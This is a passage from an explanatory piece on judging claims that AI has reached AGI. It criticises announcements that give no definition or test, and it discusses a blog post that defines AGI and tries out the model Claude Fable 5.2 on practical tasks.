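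Such a proof would be strong evidence of mathematical ability, but one problem chosen after the fact gives no success rate to compare with a person's. LeCun's examples count against the claim only if the definition includes driving and physical work, and Musk gave no definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) had already criticized Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang in September for not specifying a definition, test or threshold.

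One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* shows that a claim is easier to judge when it comes with a definition. The post defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, explicitly excluding physical work. It then describes using Claude Fable 5.2 for jobs such as reprogramming a small keyboard and launching a business, and concludes that the model is "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. A few demonstrations can't establish how the model compares with most experts on most tasks, but the definition would at least let a critic know which experts to recruit and what to ask them to do.
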